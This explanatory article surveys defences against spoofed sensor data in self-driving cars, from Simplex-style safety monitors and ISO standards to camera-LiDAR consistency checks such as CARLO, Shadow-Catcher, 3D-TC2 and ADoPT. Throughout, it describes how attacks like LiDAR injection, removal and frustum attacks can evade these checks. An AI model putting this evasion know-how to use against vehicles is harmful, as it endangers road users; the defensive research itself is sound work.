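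Finally, the design needs to define what happens when the checking stage itself fails. A watchdog, which is a timer that runs outside the checks, can mark data as unchecked if no result arrives in time, so that a crash never counts as a pass. Nesti and colleagues used a similar method on a second system, an inverted pendulum that a motor keeps upright. A monitor checked every 2 milliseconds whether the neural network had delivered fresh output, so that a simpler controller could take over if it had not.

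To simulate an attack on the rover, the team used the internet connection to double the neural network's speed commands. The safety monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover completed its 20 m corridor course. The team concedes that this might not be a proper cyberattack, and they did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor.

### Why isolation can't detect false light

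None of these measures would detect a false car that a roadside laser has injected into the LiDAR data, because the parser accepts the packets and the memory, calibration and thresholds are intact. Only a check on the content of the data can reveal that the LiDAR conflicts with the camera image.

Sensor attestation has the same limit. The checking stage sends the sensor a random number, and the sensor uses a secret key to sign that number and a digital fingerprint of its firmware. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the sensor also signs its packets, the stage can reject data from an impostor on the network. Attestation can reveal a substituted device and some firmware changes, but a genuine LiDAR will sign false echoes as well as real ones. Medam describes the same gap in messages between vehicles, where a valid signature identifies the sender but does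 not show that the content is true.

### A simple component that guards a complex one

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still not feasible. The Simplex pattern, which computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, is a way to use such components anyway. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks for danger and switches to a simple, verified controller when necessary.

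The pendulum shows how such a monitor can decide when to switch. The team described its state x by two angles and the speeds at which they change, and calculated an instability index

I = xᵀPx

The matrix P was chosen so that the simple controller should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switched to that controller when the index reached 1 and returned to the neural network only when the index had fallen below 0.1, which prevented constant switching. Perception is harder to guard because no comparable equation separates safe camera images from unsafe ones.

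Perception Simplex restricts the problem to missed obstacles. Baidu Apollo 5.0 drives the vehicle, while a second detector, Depth Clustering, runs in parallel on the LiDAR data. The safety layer brakes if Depth Clustering detects an obstacle missing from Apollo's object list and the vehicle could hit it within the time it needs to stop. The design therefore compares objects after perception, although its detector starts from LiDAR measurements.

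Because the detector is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to separate it from the road at a given distance. From that they derived a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay, and D the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. The longest delays they measured in the two parts of the safety layer add up to about 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away. The mathematical analysis also leaves out the later steps that group points and filter noise.

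They tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of them. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. In the remaining 10, the detector had split one vehicle into several boxes. They concluded that it had missed no obstacles, though this conclusion depends on their judgement of the 163 cases.

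The team then ran 2,400 simulations in which a vehicle approached a stationary car at 5–40 m/s from 10–100 m away. They deleted the stationary car from Apollo's output in a third of the runs. Below the speed limit, the safety layer did as well as a vehicle that braked from the first moment, but above it, the safety layer had more collisions.

These results don't apply to spoofing, which the paper excludes. The guarantee assumes that every laser pulse returns from the first solid surface it meets. A removal attack violates that assumption and could hide a car from both Apollo and the safety layer. The safety layer could make an injection attack worse, because Depth Clustering might detect the false car and trigger the brakes even if Apollo had correctly rejected it based on the camera image.

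In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) examine when a checker may use output from the learned system it guards. Their checker may use lane positions if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, but it must not use data from a processing step that also feeds the guarded detector. If that shared step and the detector have both failed, the fault spreads to the checker with probability f₃ and a missed obstacle affects the planner with probability f₁, so the error gets through with probability f₁ × f₃. With an independent, working checker, the probability would be zero. By the same reasoning, a pre-validation stage should not reuse the driving model's filtered point cloud. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover a spoofed LiDAR, which would also feed both the checker and the detector, because it assumes that all sensors work correctly.

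Lane information made the checker less disruptive. In one simulated test, the driving model missed a stationary obstacle in the neighbouring lane. Perception Simplex braked needlessly and completed the route in only 1 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 when the checker had the lane positions. With an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, both versions stopped safely every time, while the unguarded model always crashed. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planner so that the vehicle could continue instead of just stopping, and it completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. The lane positions and the driving model's object detections came from the same neural network, so they may be less independent than the analysis assumes.

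### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. It defines "freedom from interference" as the absence of failures that spread from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. In software, such failures can spread through timing, memory and data exchange, which the isolation steps address. The standard rates safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Software elements that coexist generally have to meet the highest rating among them unless developers can show freedom from interference. Isolation therefore makes it practical to hold a small checking stage to a stricter level than the whole driving model.

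Bansal and colleagues interpret ISO 26262 as prohibiting a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning output. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate model output as well as by hardware and software errors. A checking stage that uses a neural camera detector would have to address both kinds of cause.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, when a sensor or algorithm is inadequate for the situation. It excludes cyberattacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. That standard requires developers to analyse threats, assess the risks and decide how to treat them, but does not prescribe particular technologies. A gap in a point cloud can therefore fall under ISO 26262 if the LiDAR is broken, ISO 21448 if a wet road has deflected the pulses, or ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker has removed the points. Developers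 of a checking stage have to consider all three, because the data may look the same in each case.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, vehicle approval requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system and each vehicle type to have measures that detect and prevent cyberattacks. The regulation's list of mitigations includes verifying the authenticity and integrity of received messages, which is close to a packet check. The regulation does not specifically require comparing camera and LiDAR data.

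### What manufacturers describe

The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) describes a parallel monitor that uses its own perception and algorithms to check the main system's planned trajectory for collisions, and can intervene if that trajectory is unsafe. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the collision avoidance system processes raw sensor data with both geometric algorithms and deep learning. Because it uses deep learning, it is not a pure Simplex design with a fully verifiable checker.

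Zoox follows the ISO 26262 process for its sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware. It assesses its driving software mainly through simulation, closed-course tests and road tests. Its safety framework includes no figures for how often the collision check intervenes or makes mistakes. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

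Zoox's patents contain more detail about possible designs. King, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation*, describe a secondary system that validates the primary one and can control the vehicle to avoid a collision. A patent application with the same title gives each system its own processors and memory. Zoox sought legal protection for these designs, but its robotaxis may use a different arrangement.

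Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, separates its sensors into two channels. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes one channel for cameras and another for radar and LiDAR, each of which builds its own model of the surroundings. The company has built development vehicles that can drive on either channel alone, according to its *True Redundancy*. Mobileye argues that the probability of both channels missing a critical object is the product of each channel's probability of missing it. If each missed one object in 10,000, both would miss the same object once in 100 million. That holds only if the misses are independent, and heavy fog or a shared fault could affect both channels at once.

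Two channels also need a rule for disagreements. Braking whenever any sensor requests it protects strongly against missed objects, but a single false signal can then stop the vehicle. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports that Mobileye instead proposes a "Primary Guardian Fallback" design, in which a failure must involve at least two subsystems.

*Methods and Apparatus for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on Automated Driving Systems*, a patent application from Baidu (Liu and Qu, 2021), comes closer to withholding sensor data before perception. It proposes testing each sensor against fixed objects on an HD map. If a sensor fails to identify an object that should be there, the vehicle can exclude that sensor from perception, then slow down or stop if the remaining sensors are insufficient. To distinguish an attack from bad weather, the system also compares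 how the sensors detect moving objects. It attributes a brief failure of several sensors to the environment and a long failure of only one to spoofing. The system could therefore mistake a brief attack on several sensors for bad weather.

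## How can camera images and LiDAR points be checked against each other?

A camera image records the colour seen in each direction and a point cloud records positions in space, so software has to calculate where each LiDAR point should appear in the image before it can compare the two. The points from a real car at 15 m land on pixels that show a car, while those from a fake car injected with a laser land on pixels that show empty road.

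### From a LiDAR point to a pixel

The calculation starts by pairing each image with the LiDAR points closest to it in time. A camera usually exposes an image within milliseconds, but a LiDAR scan takes about a tenth of a second, so each point needs its own timestamp from a clock shared with the camera. The software also records the time difference that remains after pairing. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues point out in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that camera–LiDAR fusion relies on the same precise synchronization, which makes deliberate delays a possible attack.

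Next, the software corrects for the vehicle's own motion by using its measured speed and rotation to move each LiDAR point to where it would have been when the camera took the image. At 50 km/h, a road sign that the LiDAR measured 15 m ahead is only 14.3 m ahead when the camera takes its image 50 milliseconds later. Turning often matters more. A vehicle that turns at 20° per second rotates by 1° in that time, which shifts the whole scene by about 17 pixels if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels.

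After this correction, the point cloud depends on the vehicle's estimate of its own trajectory, so a wrong estimate can distort a correct scan. Research results seldom reflect this risk. According to *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, the scans in KITTI and nuScenes, two well-known datasets of recorded drives, were corrected in this way before release. Tests on them therefore don't show how well a vehicle would make the correction while driving.

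The third step converts the point from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's:

p_C = R × p_L + t

Here p_L is the point's position relative to the LiDAR, R is the 3 × 3 rotation matrix between the two sensors, and t is the LiDAR's position relative to the camera. Both R and t come from the calibration. The result, p_C, places the point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it. The software discards points with a Z of zero or less, because the camera only captures what is in front of it.

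Finally, the software projects the point onto the image:

u = f × X / Z + c_u
v = f × Y / Z + c_v

where u is the pixel's column, v its row and f the focal length in pixels. The pair (c_u, c_v) is the pixel that lies straight ahead of the camera, usually near the centre of the image. Take an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with its centre at (960, 540) and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point 0.9 m to the right, 0.5 m down and 15 m ahead falls in column 1,020 and row 573.

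The formula applies to a lens that keeps straight lines straight, so the software has to remove lens distortion from the image first. It also has to allow for the sensors' different positions. A LiDAR on the roof can detect points behind a car that blocks the camera's view, and those points then land on pixels that show the car. Where near and far points fall close together in the image, the software should compare only the nearest.

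These steps are routine in sensor fusion. Encyclopedia.pub describes UP-Drive, a test vehicle with five cameras and five LiDARs that corrects its scans for motion, removes lens distortion and combines points with image content in real time on limited hardware. UP-Drive uses the result to label the points and doesn't look for false ones. A checking stage needs the same preparation, followed by a comparison of the points with the image.

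### How much disagreement is normal

Projecting a LiDAR point into the image gives the pixel where the point should appear, but the software still needs something from the image to compare it with, such as the outline of a detected car, a distinctive corner or an estimate of depth. If the LiDAR points put the left edge of a car in column 900 and the image shows it in column 912, the residual is 12 pixels. Whether that is suspicious depends on how large the ordinary errors are.

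The table gives the shift in the image from some plausible errors, again with a focal length of 1,000 pixels:

| Source of error | Assumed size | Shift at 15 m | Shift at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's stored direction | 0.1° | 1.7 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Camera's stored position | 2 cm | 1.3 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| Locating the edge in the image | 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 1 pixel |
| Timing, for an object crossing at 10 m/s | 5 ms | 3.3 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
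| Timing, for an object crossing at 10 m/s | 50 ms | 33 pixels | 12.5 pixels |

In the last row, the object moves 0.5 m between the two measurements. Motion correction doesn't remove this error, because it accounts only for the vehicle's own movement.

If the errors are independent, the expected error σ is the square root of the sum of their squares. At 40 m, σ is 2.4 pixels with the 5-millisecond timing error and 12.7 pixels with the 50-millisecond one. The software divides the residual by σ and raises a flag if the result exceeds a threshold, for instance 3. The 12-pixel residual is 5σ in the first case, so it is flagged, and 0.9σ in the second, so it passes. Better synchronization therefore lets the check detect smaller conflicts without more false alarms.

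Errors often differ between the horizontal and vertical directions, since most road users move sideways across the image. The software can then use

d² = rᵀS⁻¹r

where r holds the horizontal and vertical residuals and S is the covariance matrix, which describes the expected size of the errors in each direction and how they vary together. If the errors follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds 9.21 in 1% of correct comparisons.

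An error in the camera's direction shifts near and far objects by the same number of pixels, but far objects look smaller in the image. A rotation of 0.5° moves everything by about 9 pixels. A car 1.8 m wide fills 120 pixels at 15 m but only 9 pixels at 200 m, so at the longer distance its LiDAR points would miss it almost completely. Xia, Fadadu and colleagues at the self-driving company Aurora report in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that even a small angular displacement can badly degrade the detection of other road users, especially at long range. They trained a perception model that also detects misalignment between the sensors and estimates how large it is. Such an estimate could help a checking stage tell whether a mismatch comes from a camera that has been knocked out of position or from a car that isn't really there.

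### One pixel, many distances

Even with perfect alignment, a camera can confirm only that something lies in the direction of a LiDAR point, not how far away it is. For example, one point might be 2 m to the right, 1 m down and 20 m ahead, and another 4 m to the right, 2 m down and 40 m ahead. The projection formula divides by Z, the distance ahead, so both points fall 100 pixels to the right of the image centre and 50 pixels below it.

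The region of an image that shows a car corresponds to a frustum, a volume that widens with distance from the camera. LiDAR points anywhere inside the frustum match the car's position in the image. If the image shows a real car 40 m ahead, false points 15 m ahead in the same direction therefore pass a check that compares only these positions.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that comparing positions between the two sensors is enough to stop many simple attacks. They injected up to 200 false points into recorded scans without matching them to the camera images. Fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded against some models that fuse camera and LiDAR data. Their "frustum attack", which places the points in line with a real car, was much more successful. Fusion does not always resist simple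 injection this well, as LoGoNet's results in the ATLAS benchmark showed. A separate check can apply a stricter rule than a model that has learned how much weight to give the camera.

### Judging distance by size

The apparent size of a familiar object gives a rough distance:

Z = f × H / h

where H is the object's real height and h its height in pixels. A car 1.5 m high that is 60 pixels tall in the image is about 25 m away. If the LiDAR puts it at 32 m, it should be only 47 pixels tall, so the residual is 13 pixels.

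The 7 m disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a van 1.9 m high would also be 60 pixels tall at 32 m. If the software knows the height of a typical car to within 10% and the height of its outline to within 2 pixels, its distance estimate at 25 m has an expected error of about 2.6 m. The disagreement is 2.7 times that, just under a threshold of 3. Larger conflicts are clearer. A real car 40 m away is about 38 pixels tall, and to look that small at 15 m it would have to be only 56 cm high. The camera must also see the whole object, because a car with its lower half behind a wall looks shorter and so seems farther away.

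Software can measure an object's height in the point cloud instead of guessing it, if the points are dense enough. According to Guesmi and Shafique, the Velodyne VLP-16 has 16 vertical channels across 30°, or one every 2°. At 32 m its rows of points are 1.1 m apart, so only one or two may hit a car. The VLS-128 has 128 channels across 40°, which puts the rows about 18 cm apart on average at that distance. But measuring the height also lets an attacker pass the check with false points that form a car 1.9 m high at 32 m, since these would match the image.

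### Judging distance with two cameras

Two cameras can measure distance without knowing what the object is, from the disparity between their images. A small error δd in that disparity causes a distance error of about

δZ = Z² × δd / (f × b)

where b is the spacing between the cameras. With a spacing of 0.5 m, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is 0.1 m at 15 m, 0.8 m at 40 m and 3.2 m at 80 m. Doubling the distance quadruples the error. At 32 m it is 0.5 m, so the 7 m conflict that the size check narrowly missed would be obvious.

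These figures hold only if the software has matched the right pixels. On a blank wall or a row of identical railings, its match may be wrong by many pixels, and an attacker can cause such errors deliberately with some printed patterns. Darkness and fog also affect both cameras at once.

A neural network can also estimate depth from a single image, but less accurately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) chose the stereo network PSMNet for the check in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They put its error at under 2%, compared with around 9% for one of the best single-image networks at the time.

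Disagreement between stereo images can also expose mistakes in the perception software. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) looked for a camera-based object detector's errors by checking for inconsistencies between the two images of a stereo pair and between successive images. Their classifier, trained only on synthetic data, identified these errors in real KITTI recordings with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The images in that test were correct, so it did not measure how well the method detects false sensor data.

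Spencer Hallyburton, the fusion study's lead author, told Autonomous Vehicle International that stereo cameras were more likely to provide a reliable check. Hallyburton added that no software had been validated well enough to decide whether LiDAR and stereo data were consistent, or what to do if they weren't.

### LIFE's three tests

Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, presented a system named LIFE that looks for conflicts at several levels. Hallyburton and colleagues describe its three tests:

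- Object matching compares the objects that separate detectors have found in the camera and LiDAR data, as seen from the front of the vehicle.
- The corresponding-point test takes distinctive points in the camera image and checks them against the raw LiDAR data, arranged as a depth image in which each pixel holds a distance.
- The sensor reliability test uses machine learning to predict what a sensor should report and compares the prediction with the actual data.

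For the false car at 15 m, object matching would find a LiDAR object with no counterpart in the image. If there were too few injected points for a detector to recognise a car, that test would have nothing to match, but the corresponding-point test might still find distances that don't fit the image. The reliability test could respond to a sudden change, such as the appearance of a car.

Liu and Park tested the system with LiDAR data and stereo images. Jakobsen, Knudsen and Andersen report in *Analysis of Sensor Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* that the system detected 100% of attacks on cameras, 97% of LiDAR spoofing attacks and 96% of saturation attacks, which overwhelm a LiDAR with strong light. They give no false alarm rates with these figures.

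The spoofing attacks were also simple. Hallyburton and colleagues note that the attacker did not try to keep the false points consistent with the image, and Duke's Cyber-Physical Systems Lab suggests that the frustum attack would pass LIFE as well. LIFE would also miss adversarial examples, which are objects or patterns that cause a perception model to make mistakes. For example, a sticker that makes a detector misread a stop sign is a real object, and the camera records it correctly. According to Jakobsen and colleagues, an attacker could also evade LIFE by gradually changing the data from both sensors together, because LIFE detects sudden shifts.

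Liu and Park criticize some existing fusion models for first finding objects in the image and then looking for LiDAR points only in those regions, because the later steps miss any object the camera misses. A plausibility check that worked this way would never examine a false car in the LiDAR data on an empty road, because there would be no camera object to start from. The check therefore has to search both from image to points and from points to image.

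### Other comparisons of objects

Several other designs compare camera and LiDAR results after object detection. *VaLID* (2024) keeps the LiDAR and camera detectors separate and combines their results as a verification step. It is designed to make detection more reliable, not to defend against an attacker.

*Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (2023) considers malware in one sensor's firmware or driver that can alter only that sensor's raw data. The attacker doesn't know the surrounding scene or have access to the driving software, but can still seriously disrupt perception and tracking in a vehicle with several sensors. As defences, the paper proposes a monitor that looks for asymmetry between the sensors' data and a method that matches the tracks of LiDAR objects with those from a single camera. Comparing tracks lets the software judge a conflict using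 data from more than one moment, but it must wait for several measurements.

A Zoox patent, *Detecting Errors in Sensor Data*, describes comparing each sensor's estimate of the surrounding objects with an estimate based on all the sensors together. A difference can trigger a response by the vehicle or provide training data for a machine-learning system. A weakness is that the combined estimate includes the faulty sensor's error. If three sensors are weighted equally and one places a car 3 m too close, the average is 1 m too close. The faulty sensor then differs from the average by 2 m and each healthy one by 1 m, so a threshold of 0.9 m would flag all three.

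### Zhang's comparison of two depth maps

Zhang's thesis develops the 2021 stereo method, which uses one LiDAR and two cameras and needs no object detector. PSMNet compares the two camera images and estimates a disparity for every pixel of one of them, the reference image. The software then projects the LiDAR points onto the same image and converts their distances to disparities with the stereo formula. This gives two depth maps from the same viewpoint. The point cloud is much sparser than the image, so the maps can be compared only where a LiDAR point lands.

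A pixel counts as inconsistent if its two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. With the camera pair from the earlier example, a false LiDAR point at 15 m has a disparity of 33 pixels. If the images show a surface 40 m away, its disparity is 12.5 pixels, so the two differ by more than 20 pixels. But the pixel would pass if the LiDAR placed that surface anywhere between about 32 and 53 m, because the difference would stay within 3 pixels. The 5% condition matters only for surfaces closer than about 8 m.

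The software then calculates the share of compared pixels that are inconsistent:

E = inconsistent pixels / compared pixels

The check raises a flag if E, the disagreement between the camera image and the LiDAR points, exceeds a threshold. For a chosen false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that 1% of attack-free samples exceed. Some disagreement is normal. E was below 20% in most attack-free cases and above 25% in most attacks.

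Zhang tested the method on 1,000 sets of recorded data from KITTI. The LiDAR attack was the same false object, 2.5 m wide, that had deceived the undefended detector. The camera attack was a bright round spot with a radius of 187–375 pixels. The images were only 375 pixels high, so even the smallest spot stretched from top to bottom. The tests covered attacks on every single sensor and every combination of sensors. For comparison, Zhang also built an object-level check that looked for mismatches between a LiDAR detector and a camera detector. The average detection rates were:

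| Method | One LiDAR, two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Depth maps, 0% chosen false alarm rate | 99.46% | 99.94% |
| Depth maps, 1% chosen false alarm rate | 99.89% | 99.97% |
| Depth maps, 5% chosen false alarm rate | 99.91% | 100% |
| Objects, 50% overlap required | 65.32% | 67.17% |
| Objects, 70% overlap required | 59.54% | 63.39% |

Zhang attributes the gap to attacks that cover only part of an important object, or no important object at all. In those cases, an object-level check may find nothing wrong even though the depth maps differ. Some of the attacks that only the depth-map comparison detected may therefore have been harmless to object detection.

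The chosen false alarm rates apply to the attack-free samples used to set the threshold, and might differ on other roads or in other weather. PSMNet was also trained partly on KITTI images, which probably helped it with similar scenes from the same cameras.

In further tests, the method detected larger attacks more reliably. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, it detected nearly all false LiDAR objects 1.5 m wide, but narrower ones less often. It detected over 90% of camera attacks when the bright spot covered 24% of the image, but few when it covered 5–15%. Zhang argues that the missed attacks matter less because they do little harm to object detectors. In the LiDAR tests, false objects 1.5 m wide, which the check caught almost every time, lowered an object detector's average precision by only 0.06.

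That argument is weaker for a single distant object. Because E covers the whole view, a false object has to affect many pixels to change E much. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 40 m away fills about 45 by 38 pixels, less than 1% of an image the size of KITTI's. Calculating E separately for each part of the image would make such a car stand out more, but the results would be less stable because each part would contain fewer points.

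### Finding the false sensor

To identify which sensor is false, Zhang adds a third camera and compares the sensors in groups of three. Camera 3 provides the reference image, so every group includes it. A false sensor should raise E above the threshold in each group that contains it. The identification rates below are for a chosen false alarm rate of 1%:

| False sensor | LiDAR, cameras 1 and 3 | LiDAR, cameras 2 and 3 | Cameras 1, 2 and 3 | Correctly identified |
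|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Normal | Normal | – |
| LiDAR | Flag | Flag | Normal | 98.8% |
| Camera 1 | Flag | Normal | Flag | 97.0% |
| Camera 2 | Normal | Flag | Flag | 97.6% |
| Camera 3 | Flag | Flag | Flag | 99.2% |

Identification is more sensitive to false alarms than detection is. If camera 1 is false and the second group also raises a flag by mistake, the flags wrongly point to camera 3. When Zhang increased the chosen false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the average identification rate fell from 98.2% to 95.8%.

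With more cameras, the method can identify more than one false sensor. When every group raises a flag, it removes the reference camera and repeats the test with the remaining cameras. With only three cameras, the method fails if two sensors are false. For example, if the LiDAR and camera 1 are both false, all three groups raise flags, and the method identifies camera 3 as false. A vehicle acting on this result would discard a working camera and keep both false sensors.

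## How do occlusion, motion and time reveal an impossible scene?

Comparisons between sensors fail when too many of them give false data, but a single LiDAR's data can still be checked for internal contradictions. If a car stands 15 m ahead, laser pulses can't reach the road directly behind it, and a tenth of a second earlier the car must have been close to where it is now. Injected points often break one of these rules. Most published checks start from the boxes an object detector draws around objects, so the checking stage depends on its own detector.

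### Laser pulses that pass through a car

A LiDAR point marks the nearest solid surface in one direction. The space between the sensor and the point must be empty, while the space behind the point is unknown. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* describes three object detectors that did not apply this rule. Researchers moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to an open spot 5–8 m ahead of the vehicle, where nothing could have hidden the rest of the car. The detectors still reported every one as a car, nearly always with about the same confidence as before. An attacker needed only about 60 points to fake a car where a real one would have returned around 2,000.

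CARLO, the defence in the same paper, tests each box that a detector reports. Seen from the LiDAR, the box covers a frustum, and a real car should stop most of the pulses that enter it. CARLO calculates

g = points behind the box / all points in the frustum

The following counts are invented, for a frustum with 200 points:

| | In front of the box | Inside the box | Behind the box | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
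| Real car | 10 | 180 | 10 | 5% |
| False car, 60 injected points | 10 | 60 | 130 | 65% |
| False car, 180 injected points | 10 | 180 | 10 | 5% |

A real car lets only a few pulses through its windows. The false car with 60 points replaces 60 true echoes, but the other pulses still reach the road and buildings behind it. If an attacker can inject as many points as a real car would return, the false car passes the test, because the sensor keeps only one echo in each direction and so each false point deletes a true one behind it.

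If the detector's box is slightly out of place, points from the ground make real and false cars harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore uses g only for the clear cases and runs a slower test on the rest. This test divides the box into cubes 25 cm wide and calculates the share of them that laser pulses have crossed. The share is low for a real car because its outer surface blocks pulses from reaching most of the interior. The test takes about 100 ms per car, compared with 5 ms for g, but using it only for unclear cases keeps the average at 8.5 ms.

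The team set CARLO's thresholds with KITTI recordings and 600 simulated attacks, then tested it on other KITTI recordings. On average, CARLO reduced the attack success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were false, and the few real ones were cars at least 40 m away. This percentage would be lower on ordinary roads, where attacks are rare. CARLO also caught some errors that weren't caused by attacks, such as a flower bed that a detector had mistaken for a car.

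### The empty region behind an object

A real object leaves a "shadow" in the point cloud, a region behind it with no points. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) found shadows behind 597 of 607 labelled objects in 120 KITTI scenes. Most of the exceptions stood directly in front of something else, such as a pedestrian in front of a car, so it was impossible to tell which object had cast the shadow.

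Shadow-Catcher predicts where the shadow should be and looks for points inside it. It needs a box from an object detector. Lines from the LiDAR past the corners of the box give the sides of the shadow, and its length on flat ground is

l = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h the object's height and H the height of the LiDAR. With a LiDAR 2 m above the road, a car 1.5 m high whose far side is 8 m away casts a shadow 24 m long. If the object is as tall as the LiDAR or taller, the shadow has no end, so the software needs a maximum length.

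Real shadows are rarely quite empty. The predicted outline may be slightly wrong, and a tree branch or road sign may rise above the shadow. Shadow-Catcher worked best when it examined only the lowest 20 cm above the ground, where it expects nothing but echoes from the road. It also gives each point a weight, which can be written as

w = 0.5^((s + m) / α)

Here s rises from 0 next to the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, m rises from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and α controls how fast the weight falls, so points near the object and the centre line count most. The software averages the weights and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, points halfway along the shadow and halfway to its side give a score of 0.33, while points near a far corner, with s and m both 0.9, give 0.05. Hau and colleagues flagged any object with a score above 0.2.

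Because the score is an average, an attacker could push it over the threshold with a single well-placed point and make the vehicle discard a real car. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second step that classifies a suspicious shadow by the number and density of the point clusters in it. The road behind a false car is still visible and produces many dense clusters, which an attacker would have to create behind a real car. The classifier distinguished the two cases with 96% accuracy, and an attacker would have needed at least 200 extra points to make a typical real shadow look false.

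Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher on 600 KITTI scenes, each with a false car, pedestrian or cyclist of at most 200 points placed 5–8 m ahead. It detected 94% of the false objects, with a false alarm rate of 6.9%. The false alarms typically came from a larger object behind the real one, and the misses from places where the LiDAR had recorded no road surface anyway. The team used the dataset's labels and the known outlines of the false objects as boxes, so the results exclude the errors a real detector would add.

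The method is effective up to about 10 m. In KITTI, a car 5–10 m away has 2,040 points on average, far more than the simulated attacker could inject, but a car 20–25 m away has only 208. Hau and colleagues concede that no defence would work against an attacker who can match the LiDAR's point density. Later attacks got past both Shadow-Catcher and CARLO.

Shadows can also reveal real objects that a detector has missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) searches the point cloud for empty regions and works back to the obstacles that caused them. It reports high accuracy in matching shadows to objects and precise estimates of the distance to the obstacle. The method doesn't need a detector to find the object first, but the shadow must have a recognisable near edge. A removal attack that deletes every echo in a sector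 would erase that edge, because it would also delete the echoes from the road in front of the hidden car.

### Objects without a past

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher examine one scan at a time. 3D-TC2, which You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) presented in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, also uses earlier scans. A neural network called MotionNet takes the previous 20 scans and predicts the current scene as a grid seen from above, with each cell labelled as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other or background. An object detector processes the current scan, and if it reports a car where most of the predicted cells are something else, 3D-TC2 flags the car. An object injected into a single scan is missing from the earlier ones, so the predicted cells at its location are mostly background.

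To test 3D-TC2, the team injected false objects about 8 m ahead in 362 nuScenes scans. With two detectors, 3D-TC2 flagged 98% of the false cars that the detector had accepted. Recall was above 91%, but the paper uses "recall" to mean how well the check recognises both false and genuine objects.

3D-TC2 did much worse on smaller objects. It flagged only 57% of false pedestrians with one detector and 47% with the other. For false cyclists, the rates were 95% and 46%, but the 95% overstates how well the check works. Fewer than 10% of the cells inside the boxes of cyclists in unaltered scans had the right label, so MotionNet could seldom confirm a real cyclist.

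Each attack lasted for only one scan. The LiDAR in these recordings makes about 20 scans a second, so a false car that persists for a second fills the whole history that MotionNet uses for its prediction. The checking stage would therefore have to store its first flag instead of checking each scan independently. A real car that emerges from behind a lorry is also missing from earlier scans. Occlusion could help distinguish it from a false car, because earlier scans show whether the car's position was hidden or whether laser pulses were passing straight through it.

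### Following points instead of boxes

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, remove the need for a detector. Their method estimates scene flow, which is the movement of every LiDAR point from one scan to the next. For each pair of scans, it adjusts a small neural network until the moved points of the earlier scan fit the later one. It does so by minimising

L = α × L_chamfer + β × L_coherence

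The first term measures the fit by summing the squared distance from each point in one scan to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. The second term penalises neighbouring points in the same cluster for moving differently, since the parts of a solid object move together. Without this term, injected points could pull the points of real objects out of place. The weights α and β balance the two terms.

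ADoPT then moves the points of several past scans to where they should be now and lays them over the new scan. It groups points that lie close together and discards every group that contains a point from a past scan. Nothing should remain in a normal scene, but a false car that appears suddenly will remain because its group contains only new points.

This rule can fail when a false object touches a real one. A false pedestrian right beside a parked car could end up in the same group as the car's past points, and ADoPT would then treat the whole group as genuine.

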